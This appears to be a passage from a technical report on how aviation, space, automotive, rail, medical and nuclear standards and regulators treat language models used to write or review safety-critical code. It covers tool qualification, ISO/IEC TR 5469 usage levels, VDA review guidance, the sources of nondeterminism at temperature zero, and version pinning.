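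As of early December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published a policy specifically on AI-written airborne software. In *BWB and AI* (2026), the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing an AI-based design of a large aircraft, and expects the agency to hold AI output to the same safety requirements as any other design data. Two official documents cover internal use of AI rather than airborne software. The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* applies to the agency's staff and contractors, and DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) applies to the department's personnel.

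### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

Many engineers are waiting for a standard numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and committee G-34 of SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, have worked on it since 2019. The standard deals with aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning, so it will not settle how to qualify a language model as a tool.

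The 2025 draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* limits the first issue to models trained by supervised learning that stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for functions above level C, which would exclude a learned elevator controller at level A. The draft leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. Since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models, most of these models would fit the first issue poorly even if they were installed in an aircraft.

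The draft is still relevant to the argument about narrow qualification because it shows what evidence aviation specialists might accept for a learned model. The committee takes a "performance-based approach", in which developers show that a fixed model meets set thresholds and that its remaining errors are acceptable. The range-check reviewer would need similar evidence. But the committee drafted these rules for a model inside a product, at moderate levels of risk and within a wider system safety assessment. A company could cite them as a precedent when proposing a learned tool, but couldn't use them to claim compliance with DO-330.

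The standard has also taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to address, and that August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

### NASA's rules for tools and its doubts about language models

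NASA's binding rule on *Software Tool Accreditation* requires the project manager to "validate and accredit" the software tools needed to develop or maintain software, which could already include a language model used for coding. NASA defines accreditation as certifying that a tool is acceptable for a specific purpose, which resembles qualification for a stated use. Unlike the aviation rule, the requirement itself contains no exception for tools whose output someone else verifies.

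NASA explains that validation and accreditation are meant to ensure that critical tools do not introduce errors into the executable software. A language model fits this rule badly because nobody can guarantee that it won't introduce such errors. An older edition of NASA's handbook, written with conventional code generators in mind, also tells projects to validate and verify every version of such a tool and to control the versions of both the tool and its input. For a language model, the input would presumably include the prompts and any project files supplied with them.

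Newer guidance in the same handbook, NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, mainly concerns AI inside NASA's systems. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the responsible authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. NASA's reason is that there is still no provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles, so projects must keep human oversight and independent verification. The guidance encourages assurance staff to use AI to find defects and gaps in test coverage, but they must validate both how they use the tool and what it reports. Staff can therefore use an AI tool to help review software, but can't count a lack of findings as evidence that the software has no defects.

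In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed proposals to have language models write or criticise assurance arguments, which set out why the evidence shows that a system is safe enough. A suggestion in the FAA's roadmap that AI could generate certification documents helped prompt the review. Their findings are research, not NASA policy, and concern safety arguments rather than code.

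Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, eight of which tested whether the idea worked. Some studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation used in these arguments, although the answers were in manuals available online. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something that people had written. In one of these, a model received 58 propositions from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider and had to find defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. Graydon and Lehman objected that the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating their training data. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real aircraft project needs.

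Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that AI tools for assurance arguments work, and that using them might reduce safety or fail to save money. The hard part of an assurance argument is thinking about how the system could fail, and engineers may be tempted to skip it if a model does the writing. Supervising a model is also a different task from writing the argument, and they wanted experiments on how well people supervise.

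The models in these studies are now old, and a current model would probably do better on the same tests, but that wouldn't answer the criticism of the tests themselves. Graydon and Lehman want to know whether engineers working with a model produce better results than the alternatives, including engineers working alone or with a good checklist. The aviation rule on qualified tools calls for a similar comparison. A study of how often a model matches a human answer can't provide that comparison, because it doesn't measure the performance of the people who will use the model.

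### The European space sector

At the European Space Agency's *Software Product Assurance Conference 2025*, Peter Seres of the company Astra Labs gave a talk on 23 September with a slide that described qualification under DO-330 as "currently not feasible for LLMs". The agency has not adopted this position. Seres recommends tracking and review instead, and Astra Labs sells a product built around them.

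Seres's talk compared language models with four quality goals for checking development processes, but it did not work through the DO-330 objectives to show which ones a model would fail. Seres thought a well-engineered system could already guarantee factual accuracy, but that consistency still suffered in unusual cases, models could have subtle hidden intentions, and their inner workings remained largely unexplained. Consistency may improve as models do, but better performance alone would not make a model's workings easier to explain. Seres also wanted projects to declare any use of a language model in their software product assurance plan, so the customer would know from the start.

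Seres related these goals to the *Machine learning handbook*, which ECSS issued in November 2024 as supporting material for its standards. ECSS is a partnership of European space agencies and industry that writes the standards European space projects use. The handbook treats an AI function as part of a complete space system, so Seres was applying its ideas to a different problem.

Other speakers at the conference were equally cautious. Thales Alenia Space (2025), which builds satellites, reported that no universally accepted standards existed for validating safety-critical AI in space, and that ECSS had designed its framework mainly for traditional systems. *Automated AI-Driven Code Repair* (Fonseca, Nunes and Silva, 2025) described its tool as an exploratory prototype that was not in production use and should not be assumed to be compliant.

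European space companies do use DO-330 for other tools. GTD's *Towards an affordable Cat-A FSW process* reports that a set of tools for the most critical class of flight software is being qualified to TQL-5. An AI reviewer would most likely need the same level, so GTD's evidence, once complete, could give the sector an example of what a model would have to match.

### Support for the three views

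These texts mostly support verifying everything an AI tool produces, although several of them leave room for qualification.

| Body and text | Closest view | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, discussion paper | Full verification, or qualification in proportion to risk | How to qualify a learned tool, and whether the paragraph covers code generators |
| FAA, roadmap | Full verification under existing rules | What evidence would earn credit for a language model |
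| SAE and EUROCAE, draft standard | None, since it covers AI in products | Whether its performance evidence could also support a tool |
| NASA, tool requirement and AI guidance | Accreditation for a specific purpose, plus independent verification | How to validate a tool that may introduce errors |
| Seres, conference talk | Full verification | What would make DO-330 qualification feasible |

None of the five discusses qualifying only the checker of AI-written code, so the case for that approach still has to rest on DO-333 and DO-330. EASA's paragraph is compatible with it, because EASA asks for independent verification but doesn't require a person to do it. The word "fully" in that paragraph is harder for a team using a prover to satisfy, because a proof may cover only some of the requirements.

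## What automotive, industrial, rail, medical and nuclear bodies have said

Outside aviation, the most useful document for classifying a language model is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. The report applies to all industries and also covers AI that engineers use only while developing a safety function. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

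### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC observed that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some prohibited it. They proposed a two-part classification, in which one part, the usage level, describes where the AI is used and how much it can decide.

| Usage level | Where the AI is used |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
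| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Only during development, with automatic decisions possible |
| B2 | Only during development, without automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Isolated, so that it cannot affect the safety function |

The technology class describes how far known methods can show that the AI has the properties its use requires. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional design and testing methods. For class III, no known methods are sufficient.

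A model that writes the elevator function belongs at level B1, although the definition is ambiguous. TR 5469 assigns B1 where "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible", which could mean that the AI makes decisions about the function or that the finished function makes decisions. Validas reads it the first way, and puts AI that influences the product's code or tests at B1 and AI that only assists engineers at B2. The elevator function moves a control surface automatically, so the model that writes it is at B1 on either reading. If the function only displayed a warning, the model might be at B1 on one reading and B2 on the other.

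The model that looks for missing range checks is harder to classify. It assists engineers, which suggests B2. But if engineers skip their own review whenever the model reports nothing, its output effectively determines which functions pass, and B1 fits better.

A single AI component can contain parts from different classes. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. The libraries are class I because engineers can review them under existing standards, while the network is more likely class II or III. A team could therefore develop the serving software for a code generator under existing standards and still have no established method for assessing the model.

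The choice between classes II and III depends on the required properties, which the team selects for each application. To rely on a general code generator, a team would have to show that the generator correctly implements any requirement it receives. No accepted method can show this for a language model, which suggests class III. The range-check model fits class II better because the team can state the required property as a maximum miss rate on a defined kind of function and test it on samples.

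### What class III would mean for a code generator

For class II technology, TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which the team works out from existing safety principles and from its chapters on testing, system design and development processes. The entry is the same at B1 and B2, so moving to the lower level doesn't automatically reduce the work. For class III technology at any level from A1 to C, ISO and IEC knew of no properties and methods at the time of publication that would reduce the risk enough.

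Taken literally, this would rule out a class III code generator. A more sensible reading is that a team may not rely on a class III model but may use its output after verifying it independently. The classes apply to AI technology, and the C code that a language model produces is ordinary software with no AI in it, so engineers can review and test it under existing standards. The classification scheme doesn't state this, so a cautious assessor could disagree. The team couldn't avoid the problem by claiming level D, because the generated code becomes part of the safety function.

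The scheme also assumes that AI at levels A1 to C has finished learning before use. A coding agent that kept adjusting its parameters during a project would not fit the scheme, but one with a fixed model could.

In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, pointed out that the draft treated AI used in development as less critical than AI inside a safety function without considering how dangerous the whole system was. An error in generated code for a factory hoist's emergency brake could kill someone, while the same error in a minor alarm might only cause a nuisance, yet both uses could have usage level B1. DO-178C distinguishes between such cases by software level, and ISO 26262 by ASIL.

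Companies don't have to follow the scheme. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that a technical report provides guidance without mandatory requirements, and ISO and IEC describe their classification table as an example.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing it.

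TR 5469 covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. The new specification covers using AI to "design, develop and verify" them, so it explicitly includes AI-assisted verifiers as well as code generators.

Work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has been slow. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 in May 2024, according to its project page. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and Charrier still listed TS 22440 as a draft that June.

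Its Appendix C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools, could matter more to tool users than anything in TR 5469. According to Validas' *Oscar Slotosch Leads Germany's Delegation for AI Tool Qualification* (2025), national delegations disagreed before a June 2025 meeting about whether other standards should refer to the appendix or the committee should revise it. If the automotive and industrial standards both referred to it, a vendor could prepare much of the evidence for a learned tool once; otherwise, each industry might ask for different evidence about the same model. Slotosch, who led the German delegation on this question, has a commercial interest in the answer as a co-founder of Validas.

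Public descriptions of Appendix C include its subject but not its criteria, so it is unclear from them whether a team could qualify a learned tool by testing a sample of its output or would also need evidence about how the vendor trained the model.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and tools that build AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is about AI inside vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. Its guidance relates to usage levels A1, A2 and C of TR 5469, but not to the two development levels. The guidance covers a neural network that detects pedestrians, but it isn't aimed at a language model that writes conventional braking code.

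Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in the frameworks and software tools that engineers use to develop AI models. A framework such as PyTorch supplies the routines for training a neural network, and a fault in it could produce a defective pedestrian detector. According to Validas, ISO/PAS 8800 refers to the tool clause of ISO 26262 for assessing this confidence.

Under this division, the rules for a language model depend, oddly, on what it writes. A model that writes the program that trains the pedestrian detector is arguably a tool for developing AI and falls under clause 15. If the same model writes the braking code, it is an ordinary development tool, and the team has to use ISO 26262 directly.

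Validas suggests that tools for training AI models can often be graded TCL1, because tests of the finished model will expose many training errors. Tools that evaluate the finished model would typically need TCL3, because a mistake there can make a bad model look acceptable. The same reasoning supports qualifying only the tool that checks AI-written code, not the one that generates it.

Validas illustrates this with a tool that calculates a model's accuracy. Testers can qualify it by giving it different combinations of correct and incorrect results, including empty sets and zero counts, and comparing its answers with those from the formula. Qualifying a language model that judges code is much harder, because no formula gives the correct answer for each test.

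Validas also argues that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 can already be applied to AI tools at levels B1 and B2. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the statement in TR 5469 that mature standards don't deal with AI, if grading a tool is treated separately from qualifying it. A car maker can grade any tool by its impact and how likely its errors are to be detected, without knowing how the tool works. If the result is TCL3, however, the tool has to be qualified, and ISO 26262's qualification methods were written for conventional programs.

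### MISRA and AI-written code

The MISRA consortium, which publishes coding rules, distinguishes conventional code generators from language models. In its introduction to the guidelines on automatic code generation, MISRA (2025) defines a generator as a tool that translates a model (an executable diagram drawn in a language such as Simulink) into source code. MISRA compares the process to compiling a program.

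Engineers can run both the diagram and the generated code. MISRA notes that ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing in such projects, which means running both on the same test cases and checking that the results are comparable. A language model writing the elevator function would usually start from a requirement in English, which nobody can run. The team would first have to build an executable model of the requirement, and if the same language model built it, the executable model and the code could contain the same misunderstanding.

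MISRA has long changed how strictly some of its C rules apply to generated code, through a scheme called recategorisation. One reason is that some rules exist only to help people read the code. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* quotes a tool supplier as saying that the adjusted guidelines are for code that no person reads or modifies. A rule against confusing the letter l with the digit 1, for example, serves no purpose in such code.

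According to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, an announcement about an analyser vendor's product, MISRA C:2025 treats AI-generated code as handwritten and does not recommend recategorisation for it. A team therefore can't claim the relaxed rules on the grounds that a machine wrote the code. This makes sense if engineers have to review the code line by line, because confusing names would make their review less reliable. The decision concerns coding rules and does not affect whether a tool needs qualification.

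### The German car industry's recommendations

VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* gives more practical advice on AI reviewers than the ISO documents do. VDA, the German automotive industry association, published it in March 2026 as a non-binding recommendation. It covers many uses of AI by the engineers who develop and build vehicles, but excludes AI functions in the vehicles themselves.

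One of these uses is reviewing development documents and code. In VDA's first example, an AI system checks a control unit's software requirements for faults such as inconsistency or vague wording. In the second, it checks the unit's software against errata, the lists of known faults that suppliers publish for their compilers and software components. This check could help with conventional tool qualification, which relies on such lists. Modern control units contain so many supplied components that checking every list by hand takes a lot of work.

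VDA requires a person to review the AI's findings and release the document. For every fault it reports, the AI must name the criterion that the document violates. To test the system, engineers give it reference documents with known faults and count the faults it finds, the faults it misses and its false alarms. They also measure how often it agrees with expert reviewers. VDA doesn't set a pass mark for these figures, so a company would have to decide how many missed faults it could accept. VDA allows a company to leave out any kind of check that the AI can't do well enough.

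VDA also divides changes to the review system into three classes:

- Class A changes are minor, such as adding a guideline similar in size and format to the existing ones. Two people review and document the change, and no new approval is necessary.
- Class B changes affect how the system works without changing its role, such as a new way of dividing documents into sections. Experts test these on representative documents.
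- Class C changes are fundamental, such as supporting a new document format, and require a full regression test and new approval.

Letting the AI release documents automatically would require a complete reassessment. These classes are more flexible than a rule that treats every new version alike, but they work best when the company makes the change itself. If a vendor replaces the underlying language model, the company may not know which class applies until it has tested the new model.

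A separate chapter covers how to assess tools for developing AI, much like clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800. In VDA's method, engineers first identify what could go wrong in the task. They score each problem's severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores. They assess the tool's own contribution separately, using the impact and detection grades from ISO 26262.

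VDA demonstrates this on an invented tool that records experiments and manages versions of a trained model.

| Problem | Severity × occurrence × detection | Tool impact and detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reproduce the model, because records are incomplete | 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 | TI2, TD3 | TCL3 |
| No approved model is available after a failure | 8 × 6 × 6 = 288 | TI1, TD2 | TCL1 |

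The scores are similar, but the confidence levels are at opposite ends of the scale. The tool keeps the records, so a fault in it could directly cause the first problem. Other equipment handles most of the recovery after a failure, so the tool contributes little to the second.

Multiplying scores can hide serious problems. A problem scoring 10 for severity but only 2 each for occurrence and detection would total 40. VDA therefore offers an alternative ranking that gives severity more weight. The chapter is also inconsistent, since its closing discussion describes both problems as leading to an increased confidence level, although the example gives TCL1 for one of them. VDA says these levels are for orientation and are not a formal classification under ISO 26262, so a supplier couldn't use this assessment alone to claim certification credit.

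### Rail, medicine and nuclear power

Rail software developers in Europe work under EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and uses the same tool classes, T1 to T3, as IEC 61508. A language model that writes signalling code would be T3, so the developer would need evidence either that the output conforms to its specification or that failures in the output will be detected. A developer who fully verifies the generated code can take the second option and present the reviews and tests as evidence.

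ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to validate software used in the quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort in proportion to the risk. IEC 62304, the standard for software in the devices themselves, requires makers of higher-risk software to control the versions of tools and settings that could affect it. If a language model writes infusion-pump code, the controlled items would presumably include the model's version and the prompt template.

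The FDA completed its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. It recommends matching the amount of testing to the risk, but it covers software used in production and the quality system, not the software inside a device. A company could apply it to an AI tool that sorts complaints about a pump, but would still have to verify AI-written pump code under the rules for device software.

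Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper in September 2024 setting out principles for developing AI systems for nuclear applications. The paper creates no new legal requirements, so a developer who wants to use a language model to write reactor protection software would still have to satisfy the national regulator under existing rules.

### How the documents compare

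| Sector and document | Date | Legal force | AI as a development tool | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries: ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | Informative | Yes, at levels B1 and B2 | Existing standards for class I, extra methods for class II; none known for class III |
| All industries: ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in June 2026 | None while a draft | Yes, including verification | Criteria in Appendix C not public |
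| Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary | Only tools that build AI | Confidence in frameworks and tools |
| Cars and other embedded systems: MISRA C:2025 | 2025 | Voluntary | AI-written code, but not tool qualification | The same rules as for handwritten code |
| Cars: VDA volume | March 2026 | Non-binding | AI reviewers, and tools that build AI | Tests on known faults, and release by a person |
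| Rail: EN 50716 | 2023 | Depends on law or contract | Through its general tool rules | Evidence of correct output or of error detection |
| Medicine: ISO 13485 | 2016 | Depends on national law | Through its general software rules | Validation in proportion to risk |
| Nuclear: three regulators' paper | September 2024 | Non-binding | General principles for AI | Use of the principles alongside existing rules |

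## Whether changing outputs and changing models rule out qualification

Most of these bodies leave language models to tool rules that committees wrote for conventional programs. Engineers often object that a model can't satisfy such rules because it isn't deterministic. The objection may refer to any of three problems:

- The same prompt can produce different code on different runs.
- A vendor can replace the model behind a product name.
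- A small change in the prompt can cause a large change in the code.

A team can remove most of the variation between runs by using different serving software. It can also prevent unwanted model replacements by keeping its own copy of the model, but neither step makes the model less sensitive to how a prompt is worded.

### What DO-178B meant by a deterministic tool

DO-178B, published in 1992, let applicants qualify only deterministic tools, meaning those that give "the same output for the same input data" in the same environment. Kornecki notes that this definition doesn't cover how a tool produces its output, so an applicant may not have to prove anything about the tool's internal workings. On that reading, a language model that always gave the same output for the same input would count as deterministic even if nobody could explain its answers.

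The FAA thought engineers were interpreting the rule on determinism too strictly. *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, the FAA research report behind Kornecki's handbook, quotes the agency's Order 8110.49. Under the order, a tool whose output varies still counts as deterministic if the applicant can show that every possible variation is correct. The FAA's example is a diagram editor whose output depends partly on the order of entries in internal tables, which the user doesn't control. But tools that affect the final executable program must still produce identical output.

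Two versions of Add_Trim, the bounded addition in SPARK, illustrate the difference. One returns 1000 if the sum is greater than 1000, and the other does so if the sum is greater than or equal to 1000, so both give the same result for every input. A generator that alternated between them would satisfy the relaxed interpretation, but the exception would rule it out because its code goes into the aircraft. The relaxed interpretation is more useful for a code-review tool, which would be allowed to word its findings differently each time but not to report a missing check on one run and overlook it on the next.

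The FAA's report rejected the relaxed interpretation for its own research, arguing that a correctly implemented transformation should never turn one input into two outputs. It also concluded that nobody could realistically test for determinism. Companies told the researchers they didn't know how to demonstrate it. One vendor pointed to more than 6,000 past models, which had tested its tool "only implicitly", and another relied on regression tests, which rerun old cases to see whether the results have changed. So even makers of conventional tools showed only that their output had not varied so far.

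DO-178C replaced the section of DO-178B that contained the determinism rule. Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains the three new criteria, which depend on the harm a tool could do and the credit the applicant claims, not on repeatability. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, doesn't mention determinism in its comparison of the tool sections. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-330 as a list of premises. The premises they added for TQL-3, TQL-2 and TQL-1 include detailed requirements for tests and design, but none requires the tool to repeat its output exactly.

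Repeatability still matters indirectly, because a single passed test is weak evidence about a tool that may behave differently next time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* goes further, arguing that repeating a test can't verify a system whose behaviour varies by design, and that nobody can trace a neural network's parameters back to its requirements. A team can address much of the objection about variation by changing how it runs the model. The traceability objection applies even to a model that repeats itself perfectly, but it has less force at TQL-5, where, according to Pothon, qualification requires no data from the tool's development.

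### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Random sampling would be easy to control if it were the only reason outputs changed. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature setting. With two tokens scoring 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at *T* = 1, 88% at *T* = 0.5 and 99.995% at *T* = 0.1. At temperature zero it always picks the higher-scoring one. At other temperatures, engineers can repeat the random choices by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

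The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Many models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between two of these numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 256. The result of adding three numbers therefore depends on the order:

> (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
>
> 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

More precise formats have the same problem when the numbers differ more in size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) equals 0.1.

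Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained in September 2025 that the order changes because the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had assumed that the order changed because graphics processors run calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but the company showed that this is not the main cause. The individual steps in a language model normally give identical results if the processor repeats them on the same data.

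LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. By changing the batch size, other customers' requests can change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their ranking and change the text on which every later token depends.

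DO-178B defines a deterministic tool as one that produces the same output for the same input when run in the same environment. For a model on a vendor's server, that environment would have to include other customers' traffic. The model might then meet the definition only because the environment was different on each run. That would not help an applicant, who could never recreate the same environment for a test.

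Rounding changes a token's probability most when that probability is near 50%. If rounding shifts one token's score by a small amount *d*, the token's probability *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. For a shift of 0.01, that is 0.0025 at a probability of 50%, but only about 0.00001 at 99.9%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such variations for several models and batch sizes on four types of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei.

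Even rare reversals matter in long outputs. Suppose rounding has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the choice of each token. The chance of at least one change is then about 10% in 1,000 tokens and 63% in 10,000. A coding agent can easily produce that much text on one task, and after a change, the compiler messages and files it reads may differ too.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Zhu, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large open model from the Qwen3 family, with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different answers using the standard software. The prompt asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, and all the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a similar difference in generated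 code could put a strict comparison in some outputs and a non-strict one in others.

The company then rewrote the routines for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests and the batch-invariant version took 42.

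LMSYS built on this work to add a deterministic mode to its serving program, SGLang. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, although Morph, which sells a model for editing code, doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Either slowdown would be acceptable for most safety-critical projects, since the extra wait for code is small compared with the effort of verifying it.

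A team that runs a model on its own computers may not need the special routines. It can keep the batch size constant by processing one request at a time, and turn off optimisations that change how the software divides up the work. This leaves much of the processor's capacity unused, but a project that reviews a few thousand functions may not need it.

These results refute the argument that language models cannot be qualified because they are inherently random. However, the results apply to a fixed model on fixed equipment, and a team that rents access to a model does not control the model or the equipment.

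### When the model behind a name changes

Vendors commonly offer a model under a general name, called an alias, and as a dated version. The vendor can switch the alias to a newer version whenever it chooses, but the dated version is supposed to stay the same until the vendor retires it. A project that calls the alias could have one model review its code on Monday and a different model on Tuesday.

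In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of code answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would barely notice those marks, but they could break a program that passed the answer straight to a compiler. The same could happen with newer models, because a vendor that improves a model for most customers may still make it worse for one.

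Even a dated model version may behave inconsistently, because the vendor also maintains the software that serves it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers without any change to the models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for longer prompts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a compiler bug that sometimes made the software miss the most probable tokens. A customer's record of the exact model version would not have shown either fault.

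Model retirement is a bigger problem for products with long lives. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, after 22 months. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice. In November of that year it promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise that customers could keep using them.

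By contrast, the Airbus A320 family entered service in 1988 and is still in production. If a vendor replaced its model every 18 months, engineers maintaining software for 30 years would use 20 models. Qualifying each one would require a new set of trials. At the 2,995 test cases needed to support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, that is about 60,000 cases for one narrow task.

### What version pinning has to freeze

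Version pinning means fixing everything that affects the model's output for the length of a project. The model's name covers only part of this.

| Part | How a change affects the output | How a team can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the parameter values) | They contain everything the model has learned | Store the file and check its digital fingerprint before each use |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | The model receives the same text as different tokens | Store it with the weights |
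| Prompts and sampling settings | They change the task or the choice of tokens | Put them under version control |
| Serving software | It determines the order of additions and the rounding | Store the program with all its libraries and options |
| Hardware | Another processor may divide up or round the sums differently | Keep spare processors of the same type |
| Connected tools and files | Their results become part of the model's input | Use fixed versions without internet access |

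Models with downloadable weights make most of this possible. Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the open-source serving program vLLM, so anyone can store a complete copy of the software. No vendor can withdraw that copy or change it without the team's knowledge. For a hosted model, the customer controls the prompts and settings and perhaps the connected tools, but must take the vendor's word for the rest. A contract could require the vendor to keep a dedicated server unchanged, but an assessor might still want evidence that the vendor had complied.

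Hardware is the hardest part to preserve for decades. Companies already keep old workstations to run the compiler they originally used, and they could do the same with graphics processors until the last spare failed. They would then have to move the model to a newer processor and at least rerun the qualification tests, because small rounding differences could change some answers.

Pinning also has a drawback that doesn't come from the standards. A team that keeps a model for ten years misses ten years of improvements, including better fault detection. It may reasonably decide to qualify a newer model occasionally, at a time it chooses.

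### The work after a change

DO-330 treats a change to a tool's environment differently from a change to the tool itself. In Pothon's example of a new workstation, the user only has to show that the developer's test environment still represents the one in use, and to review the user's own tests. The developer doesn't have to take part. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis identifies what needs to be verified again.

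This division works less well for a language model. A new graphics processor, which looks like a change of environment, can alter the model's answers, so the old test results may no longer hold. The developer of a conventional analyser can often limit retesting by showing that an update touched only one function. Retraining a model may change every parameter, and nobody can identify the tasks that the change leaves unaffected, so without better evidence the team has to repeat all the trials for its stated use.

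Fixing a known fault is therefore unusually risky. Suppose the range-check model misses checks that involve two related limits, and the developer retrains it on more such examples. The new version may handle those but miss others that it used to find. The old test cases can reveal some of these losses, but the team also needs new test cases.

Replacing the model frequently also prevents a team from building a service record. Pothon describes how an applicant could first qualify a checking tool at TQL-5, with limited credit. If a later verification activity then never found any errors while the tool was in use, the applicant could propose dropping that activity and use the record to help justify TQL-4. This gradual approach would suit an AI reviewer well, but it requires long use of one version because a new model would start without a record.

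### Why a repeatable model can still surprise its users

Repeatability doesn't guarantee that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, always gives the same fingerprint for the same file. But changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, which nobody can predict from the old one.

Conventional code generators usually offer this kind of regularity. Developers who had qualified such generators told the FAA's researchers that the generated code was very simple, essentially a sequence of calls to a hand-written, fully verified library. If a generator translates one addition block correctly, testers have good reason to expect it to translate the next one correctly, because the same rule handles both. These generators also had to produce no code after a failure, such as an unknown parameter. A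 language model may instead produce plausible code based on a guess at the parameter's meaning.

Prompts that people consider equivalent can lead a model to different answers. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in formatting alone, such as separators and spacing, changed the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points on one task. Newer models are probably much less sensitive, but testers still have no rule for telling which differences in wording are harmless. A team could limit the problem by generating prompts from a fixed template, but the requirement and the code inside the template would still vary from one function to the next.

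Freezing a model therefore makes its failures easier to investigate but doesn't make it more correct. When it misses a range check, engineers can reproduce the failure, vary the input and look for a pattern to add to the list of known problems. But they can't assume the model will work on a function just because it worked on a similar one.

Repeatability can be a disadvantage in a reviewer. Suppose a repeatable model overlooks 10 of 100 missing checks. A second run on the same input will overlook the same 10. If a model instead had an independent 10% chance of overlooking each missing check on every run, two runs would leave an average of only one undetected. The real benefit would be smaller, because a model tends to miss the same difficult cases each time, but some variation between runs would still help.

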